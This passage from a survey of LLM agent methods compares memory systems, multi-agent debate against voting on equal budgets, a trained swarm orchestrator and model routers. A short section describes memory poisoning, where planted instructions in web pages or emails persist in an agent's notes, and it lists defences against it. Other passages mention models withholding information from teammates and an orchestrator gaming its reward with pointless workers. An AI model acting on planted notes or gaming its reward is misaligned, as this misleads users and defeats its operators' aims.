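The methods so far help an agent keep track of what it has read or done. An agent could also learn from experience by recording which strategies worked. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google Cloud AI Research and two universities, describes an agent that does this after every task. The model first judges whether it succeeded, without seeing the correct answer. It then writes a few lessons, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a short explanation. After a failed attempt, it writes warnings. When a new task arrives, the software finds the most similar past task and adds its lessons to the agent's instructions.

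In one case, the agent had to find the date of a customer's first purchase. Without notes, it looked only at the list of recent orders and gave the wrong date. With a lesson from earlier work, it opened the full order history and got it right.

The main test was WebArena, a set of 684 tasks on working copies of websites such as a shop and a forum. Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 40.5% of them without memory and 48.8% with ReasoningBank. A system that stored complete records of past attempts reached 42.1%, and one that stored workflows from successful attempts reached 44.1%. On SWE-bench Verified, ReasoningBank's notes raised the score of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 34.2% to 38.8% and that of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 54.0% to 57.4%.

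Token use on WebArena rose only from 50,847 to 53,055 per task. The agent used about 1,500 fewer tokens to do the work but 3,700 more to judge it and write the lessons. Because it succeeded more often, tokens per completed task fell about 13%, from 125,500 to 108,700.

Notes helped more than extra attempts on the shopping tasks. Without memory, Gemini scored 39.0 with one attempt and 42.2 when it made five and picked the best. With notes and a single attempt, it scored 49.7. Adding more notes lowered the score, to 46.0 with lessons from two past tasks and 44.4 with lessons from four, perhaps because the lessons conflicted or distracted the model.

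### A growing playbook

*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes ACE, a method that puts all its lessons into one long document that the agent reads every time. The same model plays three roles. The Generator attempts a task, the Reflector works out what went right or wrong, and the Curator turns these findings into short entries. Each entry has an identifier and counts of how often it proved helpful or harmful. Ordinary software, not a model, merges new entries into the document and removes duplicates.

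The software adds entries one by one because models are bad at rewriting long notes. In an earlier system, Dynamic Cheatsheet, the model rewrote the whole document after each task. In one run, the document had grown to 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut the document to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved without notes.

On AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps such as email, DeepSeek-V3.1 averaged 42.4 without notes. ACE raised this to 59.4 after practice on training tasks with known answers, and to 57.2 without the answers. GEPA, a method that searches for better instructions, reached 46.4. ACE also helped a stronger model, GPT-5.1, which rose from 54.2 to 65.8 on the easier half of AppWorld when it updated its notes during the test. A successor described in *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution*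 (2026) needed 4.8 times fewer practice attempts than ACE to reach a higher training accuracy.

Using the playbook takes many tokens. One round of practice on 90 tasks took about 40 million, a fifth of what GEPA used. Afterward, the agent read about 366,000 tokens per task, compared with 172,000 without notes, because it rereads the playbook at every step. On the easier tasks, a single round of practice raised the completion rate from 63.7% to 72.0%, but the agent still read nearly twice as many tokens per completed task.

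Caching makes the real increase smaller. In a test with GPT-5.1, the provider could reuse earlier processing for 92% of ACE's input, which cut the bill for input by 83%. But an agent without a playbook also rereads its history at every step, so it would get a discount as well. ACE clearly makes agents more capable, but it is unclear whether it does so when the amount of computation is held equal.

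### When a lesson pays for itself

Suppose an agent uses 20,000 tokens to produce a lesson, and the lesson saves 2,000 tokens on each later task, after subtracting the tokens needed to read it. The savings equal the initial 20,000 tokens after ten tasks, or after 50 if the lesson applies to only one task in five. If the lesson also misleads the agent in one use out of ten, wasting 5,000 tokens each time, the average saving per use falls to 0.9 × 2,000 − 0.1 × 5,000 = 1,300 tokens, and the agent has to use the lesson 16 times to recover the initial tokens.

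By this measure, neither ReasoningBank nor ACE saved tokens in the experiments above. ReasoningBank used more tokens for judging and writing than it saved, and ACE made the agents read more. Both instead helped the agents complete more tasks. An operator with thousands of similar tasks could stop writing new lessons after a while and keep the savings, but the agent would then stop adapting.

### Wrong, outdated and planted notes

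Agents write wrong lessons when they misjudge their own work. The model in ReasoningBank judged its attempts correctly 73% of the time. Its errors did little harm, since simulated judges with accuracies between 70% and 90% led to similar success rates.

Reliable feedback matters more in other settings. An agent can tell that something is wrong when its program crashes, but not when it mislabels a financial document. When ACE labeled financial terms without access to the correct answers, updating its notes as it went, accuracy fell to 67.3%, from 70.7% without notes. Zhang and colleagues also told the Reflector to write harmful lessons. With a harmful lesson at every fifth step, accuracy was 76.1%, compared with 78.3% with normal notes. It fell below the level without notes, to 66.7%, only when every lesson was harmful.

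Notes can also go out of date, for example when a website moves a button. One way to check a note is to repeat old tasks with and without it, but *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents* (2026) points out that this takes many extra runs and is often impossible once the environment has changed.

Outsiders can also plant false notes, because an agent that reads web pages or emails may store a false claim or a hidden instruction from one of them. The stored note can mislead the agent in every later session, whereas without memory the damage would usually end with the session. If the memory is shared, the note also reaches other agents. Operators can limit the risk by recording the source of each note, keeping outside text apart from the agent's own lessons and having people approve important changes.

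### Does experience carry over to new tasks?

He and colleagues tested four systems that learn from experience, including ReasoningBank, on web, coding, tool-use and simulated household tasks. They let the systems collect experience on training tasks and then froze the notes. The baseline put the full records of the most similar past tasks into the context. On web tasks, distilled lessons could beat the full records, but on tool-use tasks several of the systems did worse than the baseline. A short lesson probably works well when many tasks share a strategy, and a full record when the exact commands matter.

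The order of the tasks also matters. In *LifeMem* (2026), an agent using GPT-4o-mini scored 44.1 when similar tasks came one after another and 39.6 when the order was random. Holding back new experiences until five of the same kind had accumulated recovered just under half the difference. Tests that group similar tasks may therefore overstate how much an agent would learn in an ordinary job, where requests arrive mixed together.

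*StreamMemBench* (2026) proposes a more realistic test. The system follows a recording of someone's daily life, attempts a task based on it and receives feedback. It then gets a related task, which shows whether it can use both the recording and the feedback.

Companies already sell this kind of learning. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews an agent's past sessions for recurring mistakes and useful workflows, then reorganizes the stored notes. Developers can review the changes before they take effect. Harvey, which makes AI for lawyers, reported that completion rates rose about sixfold in its own tests, partly because agents remembered how to work around problems with particular file types. A sixfold rise means that fewer than 17% of the tasks succeeded before, so the notes may have removed a few obstacles that had blocked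 most of the work. Anthropic does not say how much computation the agents used before and after.

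## Do several agents beat one on the same budget?

A developer can put several agents on the same task, but this takes many more calls to a model. With equal budgets, discussion between agents has seldom beaten a simple vote among independent answers to exam-style questions. Teams did much better than one agent on financial research that splits into separate parts, though the budgets there were only roughly equal. They did much worse on a planning task that has to proceed step by step.

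### Four ways to combine agents

Most multi-agent systems use one of these arrangements or a mixture of them:

- Voting: Several agents answer independently and the most common answer wins, as in self-consistency.
- Debate: The agents first answer independently. In each later round, every agent reads the others' answers and revises its own. A vote usually decides the result.
- Mixture-of-agents: Several models, called proposers, answer the question. In the next layer, they read all these answers and write new ones, and so on for a few layers. One last model, the aggregator, writes the final answer. The proposers can be copies of one model.
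- Central coordination: An orchestrator assigns parts of the task to workers and combines their reports.

All four can look better than they are, because researchers often compare many calls to a model with a single call. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) tested debate on 14 model-benchmark pairs, and *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) gives the averages. A single answer was correct 67.0% of the time, and debate among five agents raised this to 71.5%. But a simple vote among the five agents' first answers, before any discussion, reached 74.7%. The discussion used more computation and lowered accuracy by about 3 percentage points.

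Voting works because wrong answers vary more than correct ones. If five answers each had a 0.67 probability of being correct, independently of the others, a majority would be correct 79.5% of the time. The measured accuracy is lower, probably because copies of a model tend to get the same questions wrong.

Commercial systems raise the same problem on a larger scale. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, from June 2025, describes an orchestrator that plans a search and runs worker agents in parallel. With Claude Opus 4 as orchestrator and Claude Sonnet 4 as workers, this system scored 90.2% higher than a single Opus 4 agent on an internal test. In one example, it found the board members of all the information technology companies in the S&P 500, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

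The team also used more computation. According to Anthropic, single agents typically use about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. By these averages, a team uses nearly four times as many tokens as one agent. Anthropic does not report how a single agent would perform with that budget. On BrowseComp, a public test of web research, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Working in parallel did cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions.

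### When a gain counts

PACE is a set of rules for making such comparisons fair. It lists six resources a system can use: thinking tokens, total tokens, money, elapsed time, independent samples, and calls to outside tools or answer checkers. No experiment can hold all six equal, so researchers must declare in advance which ones they will match.

Researchers can credit a team of agents with a gain only if a baseline did worse despite using at least as much of every declared resource. They can rule out a gain if a baseline did at least as well while using no more of any of them. In the experiment by Choi and colleagues, the five first answers were part of the debate, so voting on them necessarily took less computation than the full debate. The vote still scored higher, which rules out a gain. A lower score for the vote would have been inconclusive, because the debate used more tokens.

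A formula gives the number of independent samples that use as many tokens as a debate:

k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

K is the number of agents, T is the number of rounds, and r is the fraction of an ordinary sample's tokens that are output. Suppose the question and the answer take 500 tokens each, so one sample takes 1,000 tokens and r is 0.5. Five agents that answer in two rounds make ten calls, which take 10,000 tokens. In the second round, each agent also reads the other four agents' 500-token answers, which adds another 10,000 tokens in total. The debate therefore uses as many tokens as 20 independent samples, and a third round would raise this to 35. If the agents reread every message from earlier rounds, three rounds would use more tokens than 50 samples.

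A vote of five uses much less computation than a debate among five. Many published comparisons use a baseline with about as much computation as the vote, or less.

### Debate against repeated answers

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applied these rules to 516 multi-agent configurations from nine published studies. In 123 comparisons, the multi-agent system beat a single answer and the study also reported a baseline that used several samples. In 53 of these, the multi-agent system had no advantage over the baseline with several samples. Across all comparisons with a sampled or budget-matched baseline, the multi-agent systems scored 4.2 points lower on average.

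Only about 15 of the 53 lost gains were clearly larger than chance to begin with, so they are weaker evidence than the count suggests. The selection of studies also matters, because six of the nine set out to test multi-agent systems skeptically and one supplied 180 of the 516 configurations. The audit shows that many reported gains depend on a weak baseline, but it can't show how common real gains are.

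A more direct test used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on 250 questions from MMLU-Pro. Five copies debated for three rounds and got 56.7% right, using about 19,600 tokens per question. A vote among 16 independent answers got about 58% right with 14,000 tokens. The difference in accuracy is within the margin of error, but the debate made the agents too confident. They were unanimously wrong on 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers.

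Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, found much the same with 23 small models. Three agents debating for three rounds beat a single answer by 3.3 points on school mathematics and 6.6 points on MMLU. Debate corrected more answers than it spoiled, mostly in the first exchange. But a vote among nine independent answers, which takes the same number of calls, matched debate on both tests and beat it by 2.3 points on a test of common sense.

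Results in legal reasoning were more favorable. In *L-MAD* (2026), debate on average beat a vote, though the vote used only three samples. The strongest models gained little or nothing from debate, and weaker ones such as Llama 3.1 8B got worse.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a simple model of how discussion can lower accuracy. Suppose that in each round 20% of the agents with a wrong answer switch to the right one, and 10% of those with the right answer switch to a wrong one. If half of the agents start out right, the first round adds 10 points to accuracy and takes away 5. If 80% start out right, it adds 4 and takes away 8. Over many rounds, accuracy drifts toward 0.2/(0.2 + 0.1), or 67%, so discussion helps groups that start below that level and harms those that start above it, even though agents are twice as likely to correct an error as to make one. The model leaves out the fact that real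 agents are more likely to switch when many others disagree with them.

### One long chain of reasoning

A single agent can also spend a larger budget on thinking for longer instead of answering many times. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) tested this with questions that require several linked facts. The study used four models, including DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and gave every system the same limit on thinking tokens, which a team had to divide among its members. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers across all models and two sets of questions.

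| System | 100 thinking tokens | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 29.0 | 41.8 | 42.6 |
| Workers solve steps in order | 36.4 | 37.9 | 38.7 |
| Workers solve separate parts | 32.2 | 36.9 | 39.9 |
| Workers with different roles | 36.3 | 38.1 | 42.3 |
| Debate between two agents | 37.0 | 38.8 | 42.0 |
| Judge picks one of several answers | 28.0 | 33.3 | 42.0 |

With a budget of 100 tokens, no system could reason usefully. At 1,000, the single agent was clearly ahead, partly because each team member had only a fraction of the budget. At 10,000, three of the five teams had almost caught up. The comparison favors the teams somewhat, because the budget excludes the tokens agents use to read one another's messages.

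One exception to the averages was Gemini 2.5 Pro on the harder set of questions, where debate scored 47.0% at 5,000 tokens and the single agent scored 41.9%. The single agent often stopped thinking long before it reached the limit. When Tran and Kiela told it to work through possible interpretations before answering, its score rose to 45.5%. Most of debate's lead on these questions may therefore come from making the model use more of its budget.

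They also give a mathematical reason to expect a single agent to do well. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything the single agent can read, and M the messages that agents write on the basis of C. A result called the data processing inequality says that M cannot contain more information about Y than C does:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

For example, a summary of a contract can't accurately include a clause that isn't in the contract. An ideal reader of the full contract can do at least as well as a reader of the summary, since it could write the summary itself and answer from that.

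This argument has limited practical force because no model is an ideal reader. A chain of reasoning also adds no information to a question, yet it makes models much more accurate. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves a similar result and points out that it does not determine whether debate or voting is better when both use the same number of tokens. Messages between agents are one way to use computation on the same information, and only experiments can show whether they are a good way.

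Tran and Kiela accept that the single agent's advantage can disappear when a model reads its context badly. They tested this by replacing part of the text with random tokens and giving each system 1,000 thinking tokens. The single agent was ahead when 30% of the tokens were replaced, but workers that solved steps in order did better at 70%, apparently because splitting the work into steps helped filter out the noise. When they added irrelevant sentences instead, which is a more realistic problem, the single agent stayed ahead.

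### Agents that use tools

Questions with short answers leave little work to divide among agents. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) studied longer tasks in which agents search, run programs or operate a simulated environment. It tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, alone and in four kinds of team, in 260 configurations. In the first kind of team, a central agent coordinated the others. In the second, the agents discussed the task as equals. The third combined coordination and discussion, and in the fourth the agents worked independently. Single agents and teams had the same tools and the same limit on total iterations.

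| Task | Success of one agent | Relative change with a team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance Agent) | 34.9% | +57% to +81% |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8% | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks (Workbench) | 62.9% | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 34.4% | −19% to +2% |
| Software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 56.8% | −70% to −39% |

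The average change was −0.3%, but results varied widely. In financial analysis, central coordination raised success from 34.9% to 63.1%, a relative gain of 80.8%. Three agents could separately examine news and regulation, company filings, and the effect on operations, because none of these tasks depended on the others. In PlanCraft, independent agents cut success from 56.8% to 17.0%, a relative loss of 70.0%. A single agent could make a wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting. A coordinated team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see, so only the third agent did necessary work.

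Kim and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to predict when a team of agents helps. It suggests that adding agents hurts performance once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks, because fewer errors are left to fix and coordination still uses part of the budget. On the software and command-line tasks, this rule was correct for 15 of the 16 combinations of AI model and benchmark.

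The exact threshold deserves little weight. In the table, the best team gained on office tasks although one agent already succeeded on 62.9% of them, and most teams did badly in PlanCraft more because of the order of the steps than because of the single agent's success rate. The interaction behind the threshold also becomes statistically uncertain after correcting for testing many effects on only six benchmarks. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), a later version of the paper, calls the threshold "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle". If the threshold holds even roughly, teams should become less useful on any given test as models improve.

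Another widely quoted result is that independent agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for agents under a central coordinator that checked their work. These figures are estimates, based on records of the agents' work, of how much extra work coordination failures caused. The teams failed on whole tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent. The software joined the independent agents' outputs together without a vote, so their poor results are weak evidence about self-consistency.

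The budgets were also not equal in every sense. Teams whose members communicated took 3.6 to 6.2 times as many turns as a single agent and completed a fifth to a third as many tasks per 1,000 tokens. The gain on financial analysis is large enough that a team may still be worthwhile, but a fairer baseline would give the single agent several attempts or a longer search.

### A win for mixture-of-agents

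*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026) found an advantage for teams on ordinary exam questions. The study tested Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro. A single answer was right 64.3% of the time. Within the estimated running time of about 20 single answers, voting reached at most 68.7%, debate 70.0% and mixture-of-agents 71.4%. Mixture-of-agents beat voting by 2.7 points, but each score has a margin of error of about 3 points.

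Teams compare better with a single agent when the budget is measured in running time rather than tokens, because chips can process many input tokens at once but write each answer one token at a time. In the formulas Wunderlich and colleagues used, writing a token takes about 12 times as long as reading one. The two-round debate in the example above uses as many tokens as 20 samples, but takes only as long as between 11 and 12. Both measures are legitimate, since the token count is closer to the number of FLOP and running time is closer to what an operator pays for.

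The best mixture-of-agents had five proposers and four layers. This takes 16 calls, and because the models read one another's answers, it uses more tokens than 40 separate answers if r is 0.5. But the measure can't explain the whole result. A much smaller version, with three proposers and one aggregator, scored 70.1% with only four calls. Even counting the answers the aggregator reads, this version should use fewer tokens than the ten samples with which voting reached 68.7%. More samples probably would not have helped voting much, since its accuracy leveled off at around ten.

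Sajjadi Mohammadabadi got the opposite result on the same benchmark with a smaller model from the same family. Mixture-of-agents scored 7.2 points below voting (95% interval 2.8 to 11.8) when both used the same number of tokens. The smaller model may be bad at combining answers, but results from Wunderlich and colleagues are some evidence against this. When they used Llama 3.1 8B only as the aggregator, accuracy fell only from 71.4% to 69.6%. With the 8B model in every role, mixture-of-agents was still among the most efficient methods they tried.

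Part of the disagreement could come from choosing configurations by their results. Wunderlich and colleagues tried 34 configurations and reported the best ones' scores on the same questions used to choose them. In a simulation of 20 designs with no real advantage, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found that choosing the best and ignoring the cost of the search produced a false win 24.6% of the time. Differences in prompts may also contribute. Repeating the comparison with both model sizes, new questions and a configuration fixed in advance would resolve much of the disagreement.

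The other disagreements are easier to explain. Tran and Kiela divided a fixed amount of thinking among agents, which hurts teams when the amount is small, while Wunderlich and colleagues let every agent write a full answer. Kim and colleagues used tasks that could be split into parts for agents to work on separately, but most exam questions can't be split this way. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026. Wunderlich and colleagues used only models without extended reasoning, so it is unclear whether their gain would hold for a model that already checks its own work at length.

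### When communication can add something

Agents can gain from talking if they hold different information. If every agent receives the same text, their messages can't add information about the answer. Suppose instead that three agents each hold a secret number, 0 or 1, and have to say whether the sum is odd. An agent needs all three numbers to answer, and knowing only one or two doesn't help.

Current models can be bad at pooling information that is split between agents. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave five copies of Llama 3.1 8B both shared and private clues about which of four candidates to choose. The shared clues favored the wrong candidate, and the private ones favored the right one. Debate found the right candidate 18.2% of the time, compared with 1.0% for a vote that used about as many tokens. But random guessing would have scored 25%, and a single agent with all the clues scored 92.5%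 using 777 tokens instead of 23,600. All five agents mentioned all their private clues in only 6.0% of cases.

More capable models do not necessarily share more. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, OpenAI's o3 reached only 17% of the best possible group result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%, although both had instructions to maximize the group's revenue. Several capable models withheld information even though they lost nothing by sharing it. Small incentives for sharing improved their results. Giving one agent all the information is safer than splitting it among several, whenever that agent is able and allowed to read everything.

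Sometimes the material is too long for one agent's context window, or so long that the model overlooks details. Several agents can then each read a part and report what matters. Recursive Language Models, described in the previous section, gained a lot this way. The reports still have to include the right details, and an agent can't recognize that a fact matters if its importance depends on something in another agent's part.

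A team may also benefit from using different models, since these are less likely to make the same mistakes. Extra answers help less when their errors are correlated. At a correlation of 0.5, five answers average out mistakes only about as well as 1.7 independent ones. Ferreira and colleagues found that mixed teams corrected 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, while teams made up of copies of one model corrected 42.9%. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's work, however, combining Llama with a Qwen model made their errors less correlated but barely changed the accuracy of the vote.

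Discussion is more promising when software can check the answers, for example by running a program's tests. In the earlier model of debate, 10% of correct agents switched to a wrong answer in each round. If a checker blocks nine out of ten of these switches and allows every correction, accuracy drifts toward 95% instead of 67%. A group that starts at 80% would then gain about 3 percentage points in a round instead of losing 4. But a single agent can use the same checker to choose among its own attempts, so a fair comparison has to give the checker to both the group and the single agent.

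## Can a model be trained to direct other models?

Most of the teams described above followed plans that people had written. A developer can instead train a model to decide when to delegate, to whom and with what instructions. Moonshot AI did this with Kimi K2.5, whose Agent Swarm finishes broad web searches up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent. On BrowseComp, however, the swarm is only 3 to 4 points more accurate than a single agent that can clear its context window. Fugu, from the Japanese company Sakana AI, directs models made by rival companies, and its stronger version beat the best of them on 7 of 11 tests. Much of that gain comes from matching each kind of task to the model that suits it, which takes very little computation. The rest may come from extra computation, because neither company held total computation equal in its comparisons.

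### An orchestrator with frozen workers

Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a model that can work alone or as an orchestrator. As an orchestrator, it has one extra tool for creating a worker, with a name and instructions that the orchestrator writes, and another for giving that worker a task. Each worker has its own context window, can search and browse the web, and sends back a single message when it finishes. In one demonstration, the model analyzed 24 hours of computer game video stored in 32 files. It created a worker for each file and built a web page from their reports.

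Moonshot AI trained only the orchestrator by reinforcement learning. The workers are copies of an earlier version of the same model, and their weights are frozen. Suppose ten workers each look for part of an answer, three of them make mistakes, and the final answer is still right. Training all the agents on that result would reinforce the three mistakes too. After a wrong final answer, it would discourage the good searches along with the bad ones. With frozen workers, the orchestrator can treat their reports like search results, and training only has to improve the orchestrator's decisions. Training is also more stable because the orchestrator doesn't have to keep adapting to changing workers. To save compute, Moonshot AI started with small workers and switched to larger ones later.

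The reward has three parts:

r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

The last term, r_perf, measures how well the system completed the whole task. With this term alone, training can get stuck in what Kimi Team call serial collapse, where the orchestrator does everything itself. An untrained orchestrator probably delegates badly, so at first it scores worse when it delegates than when it works alone, and training discourages delegation before it can improve. The first term, r_parallel, prevents this by rewarding the orchestrator for creating workers.

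The orchestrator can collect that reward by creating many workers with pointless tasks, which Kimi Team call spurious parallelism. The second term, r_finish, counters this by rewarding subtasks that workers complete. An orchestrator could presumably still earn both rewards by handing out trivial subtasks, but training gradually lowers λ₁ and λ₂ to zero, so the reward eventually depends only on the result.

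The training tasks included searching many independent sources, analyzing long documents and downloading large numbers of files, which a single agent would struggle to finish within its step limit. The prompts did not tell the model to delegate, but accuracy and the number of workers running in parallel rose together during training. This shows that the model learned to delegate on tasks that reward delegation, but it is weaker evidence that the model learned when not to divide a task.

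### Counting only the longest path

Kimi Team limited the length of each attempt in critical steps, a measure of how long the user has to wait. The software divides an attempt into stages. In each stage, it counts the orchestrator's own steps and those of the slowest worker:

critical steps = Σ (S_main + max S_sub)

Suppose the orchestrator takes one step to start three workers, which then take 10, 12 and 30 steps. The stage has 1 + 30 = 31 critical steps. If the orchestrator splits the longest job evenly between two workers, the slowest workers take 15 steps each, and the stage has 16 critical steps. The split almost halves the wait but saves no computation, since the total work is 53 steps in both cases.

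The measure also does not count wasted work. Another 20 workers taking 15 steps each would raise the total from 53 to 353 steps and leave the critical steps at 16. The measure is sensible for training a system for speed, but it gives the orchestrator no incentive to use less computation.

### What the swarm gains

The table gives scores for Kimi K2.5 and its successor, Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot AI released in April 2026. WideSearch tests how well a system collects long lists of facts from many websites. The metric is item-level F1, which combines the share of reported items that are correct with the share of correct items that the system found.

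| System | BrowseComp | WideSearch |
|---|---|---|
| K2.5, one agent | 60.6 | 72.7 |
| K2.5, one agent that removes old text from its context | 74.9 | – |
| K2.5 Agent Swarm | 78.4 | 79.0 |
| K2.6, one agent that removes old text from its context | 83.2 | 80.8 |
| K2.6 Agent Swarm | 86.3 | – |

Kimi Team emphasize the swarm's 17.8-point gain over a single agent on BrowseComp, but the evaluators counted any task that outgrew the single agent's context window of 256,000 tokens as a failure. With a simple rule that discards the history when it gets too long, the single agent scored 74.9, which closes about four-fifths of the gap. The swarm therefore gains mostly because each worker starts with an empty context window and reports only what matters. Kimi Team themselves describe the swarm as a form of context management.

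The remaining lead was 3.5 points for K2.5 and 3.1 for K2.6. The single K2.6 agent outscored the K2.5 swarm on both tests, so three months of ordinary model improvement raised scores more than using the swarm did. On WideSearch, part of this improvement may come from removing old tool results, which the single K2.5 agent did not do.

The time savings are larger. The swarm needed a third of the single agent's time to reach a WideSearch score of 30%, and between a fifth and a quarter of it to reach 70%. According to Kimi's launch announcement, these figures come from counting critical steps, so the actual wait also depends on how quickly the provider can run many workers at once.

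None of these comparisons held total computation equal. On BrowseComp, the orchestrator could take 15 steps and each worker 100, and K2.5 could create up to 100 workers. A swarm that finishes 4.5 times faster than a single agent takes fewer total steps only if fewer than 4.5 of its agents are active on average. A step in a worker's short context takes less attention computation than a step late in a single agent's long one, which offsets some of the extra work. The evidence supports a large gain in speed and a small gain in accuracy, but not a gain in ability per unit of computation.

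K2.6 can direct up to 300 workers and 4,000 steps, up from 100 workers and 1,500 steps for K2.5. Kimi also introduced a preview in which K2.6 coordinates people as well as agents that run on other companies' models, and reassigns a task when an agent stalls. According to Kimi's *Agent Swarm*, the system now runs on Kimi K3.

### Models that fail on different questions

K2.5's workers are copies of one model. A system that uses different models has another possible source of gain, because one model may solve problems that another can't. Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions:

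| | B is right | B is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A is right | 55 | 15 |
| A is wrong | 10 | 20 |

Model A answers 70 questions correctly and model B answers 65. A perfect router, which sends each question to a model that answers it correctly if either does, would score 80. It would use only one model per question, so it would answer ten more questions correctly than model A with almost no extra computation.

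A real router will sometimes choose the wrong model. The choice matters only for the 25 questions that exactly one model gets right. Always choosing A gets 15 of these right, or 60%, so a router has to choose correctly on more than 60% of them to improve on A alone. At 80%, it would score 75 and achieve half of the possible gain.

The perfect router's score also exaggerates how different the models are. Suppose a model always gets 50 questions right, always gets 20 wrong, and has an even chance on each of the other 30. It scores 65 on average. If it takes the test twice, at least one attempt will be right on 72.5 questions on average, so a perfect router would show a gain of 7.5 even though both attempts come from the same model. No real router could achieve that gain, because nothing about a question predicts which attempt will succeed. Choosing between the attempts requires a way to check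 the answers.

Routing is an older idea. RouterDC and Smoothie, both from 2024, try to choose the best model or response for each question, and MasRouter (2025) also chooses among team layouts that people designed. Results have been mixed. *TRINITY* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested these systems with the same seven models. On RLPR, a set of general reasoning questions, RouterDC scored 28%, below the 32% from choosing models at random.

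A cascade saves computation by sending every question to a small model first and passing it to a larger one only if the first answer looks doubtful. If the small model uses 1 unit of compute per question, the large model uses 10, and 30% of questions go on to the large model, the average is 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 4 units per question, compared with 10 for always using the large model. The weak point is the check on the first answer, which misses wrong answers that look convincing.

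### Trinity

Sakana AI based Fugu on two of its own research systems, Trinity and the Conductor. Trinity's coordinator is a language model with only 0.6 billion parameters. On each turn, it reads the question and all the work so far, then chooses one of seven larger models and assigns it one of three roles. A Thinker plans or criticizes, a Worker carries out part of the solution, and a Verifier accepts the answer or asks for a revision. The process ends when a Verifier accepts the answer or after five turns.

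The coordinator computes a hidden vector for each token it reads, and a small added layer converts one of these vectors into a score for each model and each role. Because the coordinator writes no instructions and the added layer is small, reading takes nearly all of its computation. By the 2N rule, it needs about 2% as much compute per token as a dense 32-billion-parameter model, the size of some of the workers.

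Xu and colleagues trained fewer than 20,000 parameters, using an evolutionary method. The method creates about 32 slightly altered versions of the coordinator, tries each one 16 times, and moves the parameters toward the versions that solved the most problems. A standard reinforcement learning method scored 25.3% on the programming test LiveCodeBench, compared with 61.5% for the evolutionary method. Each attempt yields only a success or a failure, and each parameter has only a tiny effect on the result, so the reinforcement learning signal was mostly noise.

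The most informative experiment kept the roles and turns but used one fixed model throughout. This separates the benefit of choosing between models from the benefit of working in several turns.

| Models used | LiveCodeBench | MATH500 | MMLU | RLPR | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trinity's choice of seven | 61.5 | 88.0 | 91.6 | 40.7 | 70.4 |
| GPT-5 only | 59.5 | 75.7 | 90.7 | 37.9 | 66.0 |
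| Gemini 2.5 Pro only | 46.5 | 83.1 | 79.4 | 43.0 | 63.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 only | 39.1 | 82.3 | 88.2 | 34.9 | 61.1 |

Trinity averaged 4.5 points more than GPT-5 did when it filled every role. A much simpler rule, using GPT-5 for LiveCodeBench and MMLU and Gemini for the other two tests, would have averaged 69.1, only 1.3 points below Trinity. The coordinator could easily learn something like this rule, since a simple classifier could tell from its hidden vectors, without error, which of the four tests a question came from. Choosing a model for each question, rather than for each test, therefore seems to have added little.

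Trinity's models could write up to 4,096 tokens in each of five turns, so Xu and colleagues also let each single model write about 20,000 tokens or revise its own answer over five turns. Trinity still did better on all four tests. This comparison is fairer than most, although the single models may not have used all 20,000 tokens.

Without limits on output length, Trinity scored 86.2% on LiveCodeBench and GPT-5 scored 83.8%. With a maximum of two turns, Trinity scored 82.3%, slightly less than GPT-5. Trinity's advantage on this test depended on using more turns, and so probably on more computation.

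Trinity scored slightly higher than the best single models on new kinds of tasks. On the AIME 2025 mathematics contest, it scored 50.0% to their 46.7%, a difference of one question out of 30.

### How Fugu picks a worker

Sakana AI released two versions of Fugu in June 2026. The plain version, which the *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes as the faster one, works like Trinity without the roles. A language model reads the request, a small added layer turns the model's hidden vector into one score per worker, and the software sends the request to the chosen worker. The pool of workers includes Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

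Training has two stages. In the first, Sakana AI runs every worker several times on each of a large number of questions with known answers and records its average success. A formula converts these averages into target probabilities:

p(j) = exp(r_j/τ) / Σ exp(r_i/τ)

Here r_j is the average success of worker j, and τ controls how strongly the targets favor the best worker. Suppose three workers solve a question 80%, 80% and 20% of the time, and τ is 0.2. The targets are then 49%, 49% and 2%. Training with only one worker labeled as best would penalize the router for choosing the other equally good one. With these targets, the router learns to choose either of the first two workers and avoid the third.

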